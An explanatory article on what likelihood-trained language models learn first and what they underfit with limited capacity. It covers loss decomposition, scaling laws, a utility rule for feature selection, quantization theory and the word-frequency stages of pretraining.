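# What likelihood-trained models learn first, and what they underfit when capacity is limited

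## What likelihood training rewards and what limited capacity means

Given the beginning of a passage, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probability. The probability a model gives to observed data is called its likelihood, and models trained to increase it are called likelihood models. Some image generators are also likelihood models, and others are closely related.

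No likelihood-trained model fits all of its data equally well. Training ends, the number of parameters is finite, and part of any text is unpredictable. The model learns some patterns early, some late, and some not at all. A few ideas from information theory and statistics explain why.

### Surprisal and loss

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Tokens given probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/32 have surprisals of 2, 1 and 5 bits. A passage made of those three tokens has a total surprisal of 8 bits, so its average loss is about 2.7 bits per token. The model's probability for the whole passage is the product of the three probabilities, 1/256, which also has a surprisal of 8 bits. Lowering the average loss is therefore the same as raising the likelihood. Many researchers use natural logarithms instead,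 which give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Some of the loss would remain however good the model was. Suppose a text records the flips of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each pays 1 bit per flip, and nothing can do better. A model that gives heads only 1/4 pays 2 bits for each head and 0.42 for each tail, or 1.21 on average. The 1 bit is irreducible loss, and the extra 0.21 is the price of the model's error. In general,

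average loss = H(data) + KL(data‖model).

H is the entropy of the data, the surprisal that would remain even with a perfect predictor. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Since training cannot change H, maximizing likelihood means minimizing the divergence. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) sets out this argument step by step.

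Irreducible loss depends on the data and on how much context the model sees. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* that more context never raises the entropy of the next token. In a detective novel, for example, the murderer's name is easier to predict from everything before it than from the last ten words. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we cannot tell from a model's loss on a single word how much of that loss was avoidable. A model underfits a kind of text when it does worse on it than is possible. High loss is weak evidence of this, because the text may be hard for any model to predict.

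The same scheme applies to images if a model generates them piece by piece. For *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) shrank photographs to 8 by 8 pixels, wrote each one as 192 colour values and trained models to predict the values in sequence. These models have an exact likelihood, and those with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the estimated irreducible loss. Diffusion models, another common type of image generator, learn to remove noise added to pictures during training. With one weighting of the noise levels, their training error gives a bound on the likelihood. Developers often choose other weightings because the pictures look better, so conclusions about likelihood apply only partly to diffusion models.

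### Why frequency counts and importance does not

The divergence between data and model splits into one divergence for each context, and the objective adds these up, in Aboulalaâ's words, "weighted by the frequency of their contexts". If a kind of context accounts for one token in a million and the model's predictions there are 10 bits worse than they could be, the average loss rises by 0.00001 bits. Predictions that are only 0.01 bits worse on a context that accounts for one token in a hundred raise it by 0.0001 bits, ten times as much.

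How much a piece of text contributes to the training loss depends on how often it occurs and how badly the model predicts it, not on whether it is important or true. A drug dosage and a website's navigation menu count equally if they occur equally often and the model predicts them equally badly. Training also rewards the model for predicting a false sentence that people often write.

Developers can change how much weight a text gets in training by changing how often it appears in the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went through their Wikipedia text 3.4 times while training a model called Chinchilla, but through only about a fifth of their news text. Their judgment about what matters thus gave an average Wikipedia article about sixteen times the influence of an average news article.

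If a model could fit everything, each context's weight in the loss would make no difference, because the loss is lowest when every context, including rare ones, has its right probabilities. The weights matter when a model has too little capacity or training to fit everything. It then lowers its average loss most by fitting patterns that are both frequent and helpful for prediction. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) ranks patterns by utility, which is frequency multiplied by the loss removed.

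The last small reductions in a model's loss can still reflect useful learning. When Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to recognize objects, performance kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the loss on the images themselves had nearly levelled off.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is asymmetric, so KL(data‖model) and KL(model‖data) are different quantities. Likelihood training minimizes the forward divergence, KL(data‖model), which averages over what occurs in the data. The reverse divergence, KL(model‖data), averages over what the model produces.

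Forward divergence penalizes a model heavily for omitting replies that people give and lightly for inventing replies that they don't, while reverse divergence does the opposite. Suppose people answer a question with a common reply 90% of the time and a rare reply 10% of the time. A model that always gives the common reply has an infinite forward divergence, because it assigns zero probability to a reply that does occur, but its reverse divergence is only 0.15 bits. A model that keeps the two replies in their 9 to 1 proportion but puts a tenth of its probability on gibberish that nobody writes has a forward divergence of 0.15 bits and an infinite reverse divergence.

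The choice of divergence matters most when a model cannot match the data exactly. Minimizing forward divergence tends to produce a model that covers all the main clusters of the data, and with limited capacity the result can be "overly diffuse" (*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 2026). Minimizing reverse divergence tends to concentrate the model on one cluster and neglect the others. However, forward divergence weights each reply by its frequency, so a finite penalty on a very rare reply may be too small to affect training much.

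Chatbot training involves both directions of divergence. Pretraining on a large corpus produces a base model, which continues text as its sources would. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences or other rewards. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates training on example answers with forward divergence, and training on rewards, in its usual form, with reverse divergence. Developers also rely on post-training to remove behaviour they dislike. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticize this practice in *Position* because it leaves the origin of the behaviour unexplained. A finding about an assistant may therefore reflect its post-training and be little evidence of what likelihood training did.

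### Undertrained or short of capacity

A model can fit something badly because it has not had enough training, or because it is too small. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, offer a way of telling these apart. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models at the company DeepMind:

L(N, D) = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β.

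L is the average loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L0 is the irreducible loss. The size term, A/N^α, is the additional loss a model with N parameters would still have after perfect training. The data term, B/D^β, is the additional loss from training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the constants. They obtained L0 = 1.82 nats, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. The original constants matched these points less well, and Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too soon. The refitted formula gives the following split for two DeepMind models trained with about the same amount of computation.

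| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Loss above L0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss is in the data term because it was trained on too little text. Chinchilla, at a quarter of the size, outperformed it by training on more. But according to the formula, a model of Chinchilla's size can never get its loss below 1.90 nats, even with endless text, whereas a model of Gopher's size could after about 16 trillion tokens.

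Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish undertrained models from those limited by capacity. A small model is undertrained if it would catch up with a particular larger one given enough data. If it would stay behind even with infinite data, it is limited by its capacity, the amount it can store and represent (which some researchers measure in bits per parameter), and closing the gap takes a larger model. Capacity in this sense concerns the whole mixture of data. In their experiments with simple artificial tasks, even the small models could have represented a solution to each task, but they failed to learn the rare ones when all the tasks had to share the same capacity.

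"Undertrained" also has a narrower use, which causes confusion. Hoffmann and colleagues applied it to models that were too large for their number of training tokens, given a fixed compute budget, and their results imply a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio minimizes the computation needed to reach a given loss in training, but it doesn't mark the point where learning stops. Chinchilla has that ratio, yet half of its avoidable loss is still in the data term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models far beyond the ratio because small models are cheap to run.

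The distinction is more reliable than the numbers. L0 is 1.69 nats with the original constants and 1.82 with the refit, a difference larger than Chinchilla's entire size term. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that such data can leave a curve poorly determined. On an artificial data set, two fits with errors within 1% of the best possible disagreed by a factor of about 75 on the computation needed to reach a certain loss when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data. The floor of 1.90 nats is also an extrapolation, to infinite data, and Huang and colleagues caution that the power laws may not hold that far out.

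The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the loss comes from. If a model completely fails to learn a pattern that governs one token in a thousand, and this adds 5 nats of loss on each of those tokens, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. How much of a text consists of such rare patterns is an empirical question, and for words the answer has long been known.

### Zipf's law

Zipf's law holds that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. If a language had 100,000 words and obeyed the law exactly, the top 100 would make up 43% of all running text, and the 90,000 rarest would make up 19%. These rare words form a long tail, a large number of items that are each negligible but together account for a substantial share of the data.

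Other kinds of patterns may be distributed similarly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They assume that the regularities of language come in levels of increasing complexity, and that each level has a times as many regularities as the one below, each q times rarer. The number of regularities with frequency f then falls off as a power of f, with exponent log a / log q. This simple derivation assumes its growth rates, so it makes a long tail of patterns plausible without establishing one.

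### Three meanings of "first"

Saying that a model learns one thing before another can mean that it learns the first thing earlier in a single training run, that it needs less training data to learn it, or that smaller models can learn it. Researchers easily switch between these meanings, partly because small models and short runs take little compute.

Wang and colleagues measured all three separately. For each token in a test set, they found the learning time, which is the point where the loss on that token makes its main drop. They followed one model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens, compared 50 runs of a smaller model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and compared 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. In every case, many tokens had early learning times and a long tail had late ones, but the same token could still come early by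 one measure and late by another.

When a model is trained on each text only once, stopping earlier in training is nearly the same as using less data. The two still differ because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, so a finished run on half the data differs from a long run stopped halfway. When a model is trained on the same text repeatedly, further steps add no new data.

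A small model can be a poor guide to what a larger one will learn. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that a tiny and a small version of GPT-2 learned grammatical phenomena in much the same order, with a correlation above 0.9 at comparable stages. But the tiny one never improved on some of them, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) selected tokens that a model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted worse as training went on. Larger models also got worse on these tokens at first, but then improved, so the small model's results alone would have wrongly suggested that the tokens couldn't be learned. For predicting which passages a large model will memorize, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that partly trained versions of the same model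 are a better guide than fully trained smaller models.

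## How a model with too little capacity chooses what to keep

Huang and colleagues worked out exactly what a model keeps when it is too small, in a setting much simpler than language. The data is a mixture of tasks, and each example is a list of random numbers labeled with its task. The model has to compute a target from the list. The target depends on certain combinations of the numbers, called the task's features, and no two tasks share a feature. A layer shared by all tasks reduces the input to N numbers, where N is the model's width. Each task then has its own readout, which computes an answer from those N numbers.

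Training minimizes the squared difference between the model's answer and the target. This is a form of likelihood training because squared error equals, up to constants, the surprisal of the target under a bell curve of fixed width centered on the answer.

### The utility rule

Let π be the frequency of a task and λ the strength of one of its features, meaning how much of the target's variance the feature explains. The feature's utility is u = π·λ. The best model of width N provably keeps the N features with the largest utility and drops the rest.

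1. Hold the shared layer fixed and find the best readout for each task. The readout recovers whatever part of a feature survives in the N numbers. If s is the share of a feature that survives, between 0 and 1, the task loses λ(1 − s) on that feature.
2. Average over tasks, weighting each by its frequency. The total loss is the sum of π·λ·(1 − s), or u(1 − s), over all features of all tasks.
3. A layer of width N can preserve N independent combinations of its input, so the shares s add up to at most N. The loss is lowest when the N features with the highest utility have s = 1 and the others have s = 0.

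Suppose a common task makes up 92% of the examples and a rare one 8%, and that each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the examples gives utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102, 0.058 and so on for the common task, and 0.08, 0.02 and so on for the rare one. Merging the two lists from highest to lowest gives the order in which the model adds features as it gets wider.

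| Width | Feature added | Its utility | Loss left on common task | Loss left on rare task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, 1st | 0.92 | 0.645 | 1.645 |
| 2 | common, 2nd | 0.23 | 0.395 | 1.645 |
| 3 | common, 3rd | 0.102 | 0.284 | 1.645 |
| 4 | rare, 1st | 0.08 | 0.284 | 0.645 |
| 5 | common, 4th | 0.058 | 0.221 | 0.645 |
| 6 | common, 5th | 0.037 | 0.181 | 0.645 |
| 7 | common, 6th | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.645 |
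| 8 | rare, 2nd | 0.02 | 0.154 | 0.395 |

A model of width 3 represents none of the rare task's features. Replacing its third common feature with the first rare one would cut the rare task's loss from 1.645 to 0.645 and raise the common task's only from 0.284 to 0.395. But the average loss would rise by 0.022, so training favors keeping the common feature.

The cutoff is sharp. A model of width 3 would keep the rare task's first feature if that task made up even slightly more than 10% of the examples, because the feature would then have more utility than the common task's third. Although the common task is 11.5 times as frequent, wide models learn only about 3.4 times as many features for it (the square root of 11.5), because its later features are weak.

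Huang and colleagues trained such models on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. In the simplest version, where every task had a single feature, a model of width N learned only the N most frequent tasks. When the researchers extended some runs from the standard 100,000 steps to a million, the models still did about as badly as guessing the average on the tasks beyond their capacity. This suggests that the models underfit the rare tasks because they lacked capacity, not because they were undertrained.

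The researchers also varied the complexity of the tasks, calling a task complex if its strength was spread over many features. In the widest range they tested, the simplest task needed 2 features to cover 90% of its signal and the most complex needed 12. In that range, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. The rarest task was also the most complex, and models learned its third feature before some later features of more frequent tasks because the strengths of its features declined so slowly. Utility still predicted the losses. A model can still start learning a complex task, but at any given width it leaves more of that task unlearned than it would of a simpler one.

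### How common tasks erase rare ones

The rule describes the best model of a given width. Training has to reach that model through many small updates, and very few of them involve the rare task.

In a model with a single neuron and two tasks of one feature each, the neuron can point towards the common feature, towards the rare one, or somewhere between. Every common example turns it a little towards the common feature, and every rare example turns it back. If the neuron has a small tilt θ towards the rare feature, G common updates in a row shrink the tilt to about θ·e^(−2ηG), where η is the size of an update. With η = 0.01, 82% of the tilt remains after 10 common updates but only 14% after 100, so after a gap of 100 the model has to learn the rare task almost from scratch.

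A wider model avoids this because updates come only from errors. Once it fits the common tasks well, their examples produce weak updates that do little damage to anything else. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined update from the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining loss. They also found that a rare feature survives only if its utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature that would otherwise occupy the space. In the worked example, this again happens at width 4.

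If only utility mattered, spacing rare examples evenly or clumping them together would make no difference. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rarest task for G steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same for every G. With the longest gap, 1,280 steps, roughly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rarest task.

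Longer gaps between special batches hurt models of every width, but narrow ones far more. In a narrow model, the rare task's signal jumped after each special batch, then fell to nearly zero before the next. In a wide model, most of the signal lasted, and each batch added to it. Medium-width models learned the task only when the gaps were short. The common tasks were hardly affected. Whether a model learns a rare task therefore depends on how long it retains the signal from each batch, as well as on how useful the task is.

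### Tests in language models

To see whether language models behave the same way, Huang and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on up to 210 billion tokens of the same text in the same order. They added to this text examples of two artificial tasks that a model would not learn from ordinary text.

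Both tasks use 100 randomly chosen tokens, each with a secret number from 0 to 99. Each example in the comparison task has two of these tokens, then a third that shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means "true". In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the first two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. The researchers used half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for training and the other half for testing, so a model that had only memorized its training examples would fail the test.

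The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared every ten batches, or about 5,000 times in a full run. The results matched those from the simple setting in four respects.

- **Loss.** Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, and each model learned tasks in order of frequency. This order included two skills from ordinary text: adding two small numbers, and continuing "it has increased from x to" with a number larger than x. Spacing mattered too. With the overall frequency held fixed, inserting 100 examples every 100 batches left a higher loss than inserting one in every batch, while short gaps made almost no difference.
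- **Test accuracy.** Larger models also did better on the unseen half of the examples. On addition, only the larger models with the more frequent examples went from memorizing to solving new cases.
- **Internal features.** A model that has learned to compare needs some internal ordering of the 100 tokens. The researchers found one, along a single direction in the model's first layer. When they replaced one token's position in the ordering with another's, the answer changed accordingly 96% of the time. Larger models and models that saw more examples represented the ordering more clearly, and the same held for the wave-like patterns that models use for addition.
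- **Gradients.** A gradient is the direction in which a batch of text pushes the parameters. Huang and colleagues compared the push from ordinary text with the push that would improve comparison, looking only at the neurons most involved in that task. In the 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.0001 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In the 20-million model the average was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch.

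The gradient result is the least direct of these. It shows that ordinary, unrelated text kept moving the neurons that the task needed, but it doesn't show steady erasure, because the positive similarity means that this text pushed slightly towards the task on average.

Comparing models that are equally good at ordinary text helps separate capacity from speed of learning. When the inserted task was fairly frequent, such models were also equally good at the task, whatever their size, so the larger models had only reached the same performance sooner. This no longer held at one example per batch, where the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off one after another while the larger models kept improving.

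A curve that is flat at 210 billion tokens could still fall with more training. But the smallest model had seen some 30,000 tokens per parameter, so too little training is an unlikely explanation for that model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or much more extreme frequencies. In the language models they varied only task frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They give competition between tasks as one explanation of why size helps, along with larger models' ability to represent more and to learn more from each example. Their results suggest that raising a task's frequency in the data may teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

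### The argument from scaling laws

Huang and colleagues also make a second, more general argument that small models permanently miss something. It starts from the previous section's scaling law, which has a size term A/N^α and a data term B/D^β (N is now the number of parameters). With unlimited data, only the size term remains, so the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. When developers instead split a fixed compute budget optimally between size and data, they say the avoidable loss falls as N^−γ. Huang and colleagues put α at about 0.46 and γ at 0.34, and infer from α > γ that a small model can never learn some of what a large model learns.

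The numbers are wrong. In the Chinchilla law, α is 0.34 with the original constants and 0.35 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. The value 0.46 looks like the exponent from the same work for how fast the best model size grows with compute. The formula also implies that α and γ are equal. When compute is divided optimally between model size and data, the data term is always α/β times the size term, so the two shrink together and their sum falls as N^−α.

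The conclusion holds without the faulty step. With unlimited data, a small model's reducible loss is just its size term. A larger model trained with the best split of compute between size and data has a reducible loss of its own, smaller size term multiplied by 1 + α/β. The larger model therefore has lower loss if it is more than (1 + α/β)^(1/α) times as big. That factor is about 7 with the refitted constants and about 10 with the original ones. If the formula holds, no amount of data lets a model match a well-trained one ten or more times its size.

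It is doubtful that the formula holds so far out. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted it to hundreds of training runs and found that it goes wrong where size and data are most out of proportion, as they are for a small model with endless data. Its predictions for runs with more data than those it was fitted to were off by 1.4% to 2% on average. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 2% is 0.04 nats, half of Chinchilla's size term. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain one source of such errors. Many researchers fit the law to runs with only one or a few ratios of tokens to parameters, which barely determines its constants, so the predictions deteriorate quickly at other ratios.

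The formula that Videau and colleagues propose instead raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + L0.

This cut the errors on longer runs by more than half. Even with unlimited data, the loss stays (A/N^α)^k above L0, so more data alone cannot bring a small model's loss down to L0. The factor by which model size must increase keeps the same form because k cancels out, but its value depends on the new constants.

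Even if the floor were well established, we still wouldn't know what the small model lacks. It might miss some patterns entirely or predict everything slightly worse. Two theories of scaling imply opposite answers.

### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text requires a very large number of discrete skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and networks acquire quanta in order of how much they reduce the loss. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, networks first acquire the quanta that apply most often.

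A smooth scaling law then follows from a long tail of quanta. Suppose the k-th most used quantum applies with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). After a model has learned the first n quanta, the loss from the rest is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. If learning a quantum takes some minimum number of examples, D examples are enough for about D^(1/(α+1)) quanta, and the loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The model learns each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that the average loss declines smoothly.

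Michaud and colleagues built a data set with this structure from 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. To solve each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular three bits out of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. Small networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The order was noisier across model sizes than across amounts of data, perhaps because a network's random starting point affects which puzzles it learns.

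The evidence from language was weaker. In EleutherAI's Pythia models, which come in a range of sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most predictions draw on many quanta, but they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. They also looked for quanta with a rough method, grouping tokens by the gradients those tokens produced in the smallest Pythia model. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicted. The method's uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

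The theory also predicts that the two exponents in the scaling law satisfy β = α/(1 + α). Chinchilla's original constants give a predicted β of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. One alternative it proposes is the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps.

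*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to repeated data. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so how many a model learns depends jointly on its size and the amount of distinct text it trains on. In the original theory, size and data impose separate limits.

Unlike Michaud and colleagues, who postulate the order of learning in their quantization model, Huang and colleagues derive it. They also differ in ranking features by frequency times strength, so a rare but strong feature can come before a common but weak one. Both theories still have a sharp cutoff, so the model contains each feature or skill fully or not at all.

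### Sharp and soft cutoffs

A small model can also degrade gradually. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before it. Each word has a fixed random list of N numbers, and training adjusts only how the model turns these numbers into predictions. Since the vocabulary has far more than N words, their lists overlap, and what the model learns about one word affects its predictions for others.

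For a word with frequency p, the share of its next-word pattern that the model captures is about

p / (p + ν),

where ν is the level at which these shares, added up over all words, equal N. A word of frequency ν is half captured. One ten times as frequent is 91% captured, and one a tenth as frequent is 9% captured. Frequent words still do best, but the model retains a little about every word. In the regression model of Huang and colleagues, the corresponding shares are all 1 or 0.

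The difference arises because Enoch and Dohmatob's word lists are fixed. Huang and colleagues train the shared layer, so it can give its whole width to the most useful features. Language models also train their word representations, which favours a sharp cutoff, but imperfect training and overlapping features could blur it. Enoch and Dohmatob say the natural next step for their theory is to include trained representations. Their model also minimizes squared error on next-word frequencies, while language models minimize surprisal.

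Average loss would not show which kind of cutoff a model has. If the vocabulary is large and obeys Zipf's law, a model whose width is the square root of the vocabulary size loses about half of the predictive information in the previous word. A model of the same width that stored the most frequent words perfectly, one per unit of width, and nothing about the others would also lose about half. The two models differ on rare words, which the first handles poorly and the second has not learned at all.

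With either kind of cutoff, more data reduces the part of the loss in Enoch and Dohmatob's formula that comes from the limited sample, but not the part caused by narrow width. When they trained the model on Wikipedia articles and on web text, the losses followed the predicted curves closely.

### Where the rule may fail

The utility rule depends on features that are independent of one another and take up equal room. Patterns in language often satisfy neither condition.

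**Shared structure.** Rare tasks in language usually share features with common ones. A legal contract in an unusual field, for example, still uses ordinary grammar. A shared feature's utility is the sum of its utilities in all the tasks that use it. If the rare task in the worked example had the same first feature as the common task, that feature's utility would be 0.92 + 0.08 = 1, and even a model of width 1 would reduce the rare task's loss from 1.645 to 0.645. A task's rarity therefore matters less than the rarity of the parts it shares with no other task. Huang and colleagues excluded such sharing from their regression tasks. In the language models, they excluded it as far as possible by choosing tasks that ordinary text was unlikely to contain.

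Some features are useless until the model has learned others. In Michaud and colleagues' puzzles, the answer depends on three bits, and a network that has identified only two of them still guesses no better than chance. Ranking features by how much loss each removes on its own therefore can't explain how a network starts learning the puzzle. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on step-by-step computations gradually build up internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly master the whole task. Michaud and colleagues suggest that skills may form a hierarchy, with some depending on others. If so, a model could learn a frequent skill late because that skill depends on a rare one.

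In the regression model every feature takes up one unit of width, and in the quantization model every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. If patterns instead take up different amounts of capacity, a model does best by keeping those that lower the loss most per unit of capacity. Suppose one pattern lowers the average loss by 0.004 bits and takes 4,000 bits to store, while another lowers it by 0.003 bits and takes 1,000. The first has the higher utility, but four patterns like the second would fit in the same space and lower the loss by three times as much.

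*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains which facts a model with limited capacity stores. An arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthplace, can't be worked out from anything else. Storing a fact that contains more information reduces loss more each time the fact comes up, but takes proportionally more capacity, so the reduction per unit of capacity depends only on the fact's frequency. The model could instead use that capacity for the general patterns of web text, where each extra unit reduces loss by less as the model grows. A fact is therefore worth storing only above a threshold frequency, which falls as models get larger.

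Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies into web text. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training tokens, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on 512 billion tokens and seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Recall began to climb when the biographies' share rose above 30%. Facts in real text differ in frequency and difficulty, so the researchers expect such jumps to show up more for individual facts than for a whole collection.

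Because the threshold applies to each fact, removing facts from the training data can increase how many a model learns. In another experiment, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers deleted nearly half of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, the model correctly answered about 40% of questions about the full set. When they deleted only three eighths, each remaining biography was still too rare, and recall stayed near zero.

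## Word frequency and the order in which language is learned

Early in pretraining, a language model learns how common each token is before it learns much about which tokens tend to occur together. It then starts to use the previous word, then the last two or three words, and later whole sentences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a unigram model uses only word frequencies and a bigram model uses one preceding word. As a neural network trains, its predictions resemble those of each of these models in turn.

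Take the sentence "The orchestra fell silent when the conductor lowered his ...". The table is an illustration with made-up predictions.

| Stage | What the model uses | Likely next words |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | nothing | every token about equally likely |
| Word frequencies | how common each token is | a comma, "the" |
| Two-word patterns | "his" | "own", "wife" |
| Three-word patterns | "lowered his" | "head", "voice" |
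| Longer context | "orchestra", "conductor" | "baton" |

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) includes outputs from a model with 124 million parameters at different stages of training. Before training, the model continued "This is" with random words such as "liqueur" and "jalapeno". After 100 steps it produced a string of commas, and after 1,000 steps a loop of phrases like "of the first of the same". After 10,000 steps it wrote "This is a great way to make a difference in your life." Across many prompts, 99.8% of the tokens at step 100 were "the", a comma or a full stop. The researchers sampled mostly from the likeliest tokens, so these outputs look more repetitive than the model's underlying predictions were.

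### How much simple statistics explain

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide the broadest evidence for these stages in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included transformers, the usual design, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The researchers measured the probability that each checkpoint gave to each of more than 110,000 words in web sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

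In every kind of model, the match with unigram probabilities peaked first, followed by the match with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the log-probability each checkpoint gave a word from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation between words.

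That figure describes a model when it depends most on word frequency. The fit peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, and always during the unigram stage. It then dropped sharply, but stayed above 50% even in the largest models. These models improved on standard benchmarks while the fit fell, so the unexplained part probably includes much of what makes them useful.

Even from a fit of 98%, we could infer little about what a model knows. A fact such as the capital of Peru affects very few words, so a model could learn or lose thousands of such facts without much change in the overall fit. The fit also doesn't show that a model computes n-gram probabilities internally, since any good predictor gives high probability to common words and phrases. The better evidence for distinct stages is that models first approach the simpler statistics and then move away from them.

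Word frequency still has some influence on a model's predictions at the end of training. Michaelov and colleagues found that trained models give common words more probability than 5-gram statistics would suggest. Some of this extra probability may be justified, since 5-gram estimates are unreliable for rare sequences.

The timing of the stages varies a great deal. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions stayed close to uniform until about step 16 and were near the unigram distribution by about step 256, after some 500 million tokens at roughly 2 million tokens per step. Chang and colleagues' model came closest to the unigram distribution after about 33 million tokens, which took about 1,000 steps. The number of updates therefore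 matters as well as the amount of text. Developers usually start with small updates and gradually increase their size, which may also matter.

### Frequent words come first

To compare models with children, Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, borrowed the concept of age of acquisition. For children, this is the age at which half of them say a given word. For a model, they defined it as the training step at which the word's average surprisal has fallen halfway from the level expected from random guessing to the lowest level the model reaches for that word.

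Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tracked when four kinds of model learned about 600 words. Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned each word, but only about 1% of the variation in when children did. The models' first words included "the", "and" and "of", and their last included "giraffe", "pancake" and "popsicle". Children start with words like "mommy", "ball" and "woof", and learn "if" and "which" late. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on books and Wikipedia, while the children's word frequencies came from speech addressed to children. But Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, trained some models on child-directed speech and still found only weak correlations with the order in which children learn words.

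During the unigram stage, a model can predict rare words worse than random guessing would. At the start of training, it gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, which is far too high for a rare word like "lollipop". As the model learns how rare the word is, its surprisal on "lollipop" rises. It falls only later, when the model learns which contexts make the word likely.

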